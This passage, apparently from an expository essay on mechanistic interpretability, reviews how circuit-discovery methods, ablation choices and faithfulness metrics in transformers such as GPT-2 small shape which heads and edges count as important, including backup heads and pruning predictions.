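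Other searches return heads instead of edges. Andersen and colleagues used one of these, a pruning step, to speed up path patching, and found that it can't replace path patching. On a task about gendered pronouns, ordinary pruning kept 87 heads, and a version that compared clean and counterfactual prompts kept 38. Even the second version's circuits were larger than path patching's. On a task about Python documentation, though, the second version's circuit missed some of the heads that path patching had found and still performed better than the path patching circuit, so the path patching circuit wasn't the only good answer.

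*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that a list of heads also can't distinguish two circuits with the same components but different connections. Some researchers turn a list into a graph by including every edge between important heads, which can add edges that do nothing.

### Faithfulness depends on what we ablate

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much a circuit's score depends on the testing method. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of edges, but their faithfulness test ablated nodes. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection between the heads inside it working, including connections that aren't part of the explanation.

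When Miller and colleagues repeated the test by ablating edges instead, the scores were substantially higher. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim ablates edges only at the positions that the circuit specifies, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model, so the edges left out must have been lowering it on balance. A circuit can also err by lacking something useful, and an average near 100% can include both kinds of error.

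Other choices also changed the scores, which fell when the researchers used outputs from single prompts instead of mean outputs, and when they ablated every position. Scores rose when they averaged the percentages from individual prompts instead of dividing one average by another. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

Some of these differences have no correct resolution, as a tiny transformer with known workings shows. The model calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are "x", and one of its edges carries only information about position. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, but replacing it with zeros removes information the model needs. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under ablation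 with values from another prompt. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

They advise testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges, testing a circuit with specified positions at those positions, and describing the whole procedure. This makes an edge-level claim testable, but a circuit can score well and still leave out backups.

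The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) has made it easier to compare search methods under shared conditions. *MIB* found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were the best at locating circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients in the benchmark's two best attribution methods and found that this worked well for edges in Llama 3.1.

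These results are progress toward finding small circuits that behave like the full model. But the benchmark measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, and doesn't test whether the circuit and the full model respond alike when parts of the circuit are removed. A method could rank highly and still miss every dormant backup. Interaction effects may also be rarer in some benchmarks than in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from programs to test circuit discovery, and in 99 of them every interaction was effectively zero.

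*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests published circuits alongside the circuits that search methods find, rather than assuming the published ones are correct. It also allows that a different circuit may reproduce the behaviour equally well. This seems the right approach for the indirect object circuit, because that circuit is incomplete.

### What should "important" mean?

McGrath and colleagues warn that judging a component's importance by the damage its removal does can misdescribe the intact network, even though researchers have described ablation as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability. The total effect is measured after the network has responded to the damage. If we want to know which components produced an answer, it doesn't matter whether a backup would have produced it without them.

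Rushing and Nanda are less worried about ablation in practice. Compensation for a single head is usually incomplete, so removing an important head still causes a small but noticeable drop. For example, head 9.9 fell from first place to twelfth when its output was replaced in the clean run, but a search for the top 26 heads would still find it.

Their argument defends finding heads better than it defends measuring them. An effect of −0.4 may be large enough to notice and still be only a fifth of the head's direct effect. The argument also depends on how incomplete the compensation is. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers ranked between 4th and 12th when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored the heads' outputs, but between 15th and 128th when they replaced those outputs. Rushing and Nanda themselves found a head in Pythia-410M, 20.14, whose direct effect the rest of the network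 may almost fully restore.

The two scores partly measure different things. A direct contribution measures what a head itself adds to the answer, while a total effect measures how far the answer depends on that head. A head can produce an answer that doesn't depend on it, because another head would have supplied the same answer. Neither score is a general measure of importance. The S-Inhibition Heads, for example, add little to the logits directly, but the model gets the task wrong when they carry the wrong information. For the same reason, Khemais concludes that an ablation with no effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant, and that a successful patch doesn't show that it is necessary.

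### Choosing a score for the purpose

Edge scores are the better starting point for tracing a mechanism because they show which component uses a head's output and through which input. The researcher should state which components were frozen and test the proposed edges by changing the sender and observing how the receiver changes. Joint ablations then show whether the mechanism has a backup that was not visible in the single-edge scores.

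The total effect is the right score for predicting what pruning a head will do, because all the later components in the pruned model will respond to the change. Zero is the right replacement value, even if it is a poor choice for other purposes, because pruning removes the head's output entirely. But zeroing each component separately isn't enough if many will be removed.

In a test on factual prompts, Guo and colleagues kept only two of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers and zeroed the other 22. When they chose the two by the effects of swapping outputs between prompts, the model still gave the right answer 70.0% of the time and kept 78.5% of the logit difference. When they chose by the effects of zeroing one layer at a time, the figures were 57.4% and 26.4%. The effects of zeroing one layer with the other 23 left intact poorly predicted the effects of zeroing 22 at once, even though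 the replacement value was the same. This is one task in one small model, so it doesn't establish that swapping is generally the better way to decide what to prune.

Editing a model's weights raises a similar problem, because an edit affects every prompt and every position. The best test is to make the planned edit, or an equivalent change to the activations, and let the whole network recompute. If that takes too much compute, the size of the interactions partly indicates how far to trust a prediction from separate effects. In small transformers that Khemais trained on a lookup task, predictions tended to be worse when interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83 across 39 combinations of removed components). A cutoff that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed to do so in the other 25.

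Adding one more component to an edit can reverse its result. In another of Khemais's networks, two prompts called for opposite rules. Removing an MLP made the network follow one rule on both prompts. Also removing a head from the same layer made it follow the other rule on both.
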